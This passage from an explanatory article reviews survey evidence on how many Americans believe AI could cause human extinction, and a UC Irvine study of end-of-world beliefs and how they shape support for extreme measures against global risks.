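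Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were hiding their real views. It asked them what share of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. Someone afraid of seeming irrational might deny believing this but still answer honestly about other people. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they believed it themselves.

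The share of people who admitted to these fears was lower than the guesses about others. If people had been exaggerating their own fears, we might expect it to be higher, so if anything, some may have been playing them down. But Rethink Priorities cautions that people may have overestimated how worried others were, or found the question confusing.

Honest mistakes could easily make the average guess too high. If the true share is 9%, someone who has no idea and guesses 50% is 41 points too high, but nobody can be more than 9 points too low. Such guesses affect the median less, and the median guess was only 4 points above the share who said they believed it. That gap is too small to show that many people were hiding their fears.

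### Expecting the end of the world

For some Americans, expecting extinction from AI may be part of a wider belief that the world will end soon. Matthew Billet, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and three colleagues studied such beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. Nearly a third of their 1,409 American participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

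That doesn't mean a third of Americans expect human extinction. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean extinction by "the end of the world", while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia or the physical destruction of the Earth. The researchers also recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the total depends partly on how many people came from each group.

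Narrower questions produce lower figures. In September 2025, 14% of Americans told YouGov that the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation would happen in their lifetime, and another 32% expected it later. In January 2022, 9% of Britons told YouGov that a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime.

Billet's team was mainly interested in how such beliefs affect people's responses to danger. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, the researchers developed a questionnaire covering five aspects of belief:

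- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much control the respondent has over it
- whether it will be good or bad

Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they could tolerate and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

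People who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who thought humans would cause the end also considered the risks more severe. But people who believed a divine force would cause it were less willing to support such measures. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies.

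These results are some evidence that people mean what they say about the end of the world, because their beliefs fit their other attitudes in understandable ways. A tendency to agree with dramatic statements could explain why people who thought the end was near also supported drastic action, but it couldn't easily explain why people who believed in divine causes tended to support it less.

The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end of the world would be good were more tolerant of risk but also more supportive of extreme measures against it.

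The study has limits as a guide to opinion about AI. Only about a fifth of participants would have read about technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The study measured what people said they would support, and people can endorse a huge budget in a survey without giving anything up. It also can't show that beliefs about the end of the world caused people's other attitudes.

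Still, the findings offer another reason why so few voters who say AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a political priority. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who feel they have some control over the apocalypse are more willing to accept dramatic government action. People who think the end of the world is up to God may sincerely expect it and still see little point in asking politicians to prevent it.
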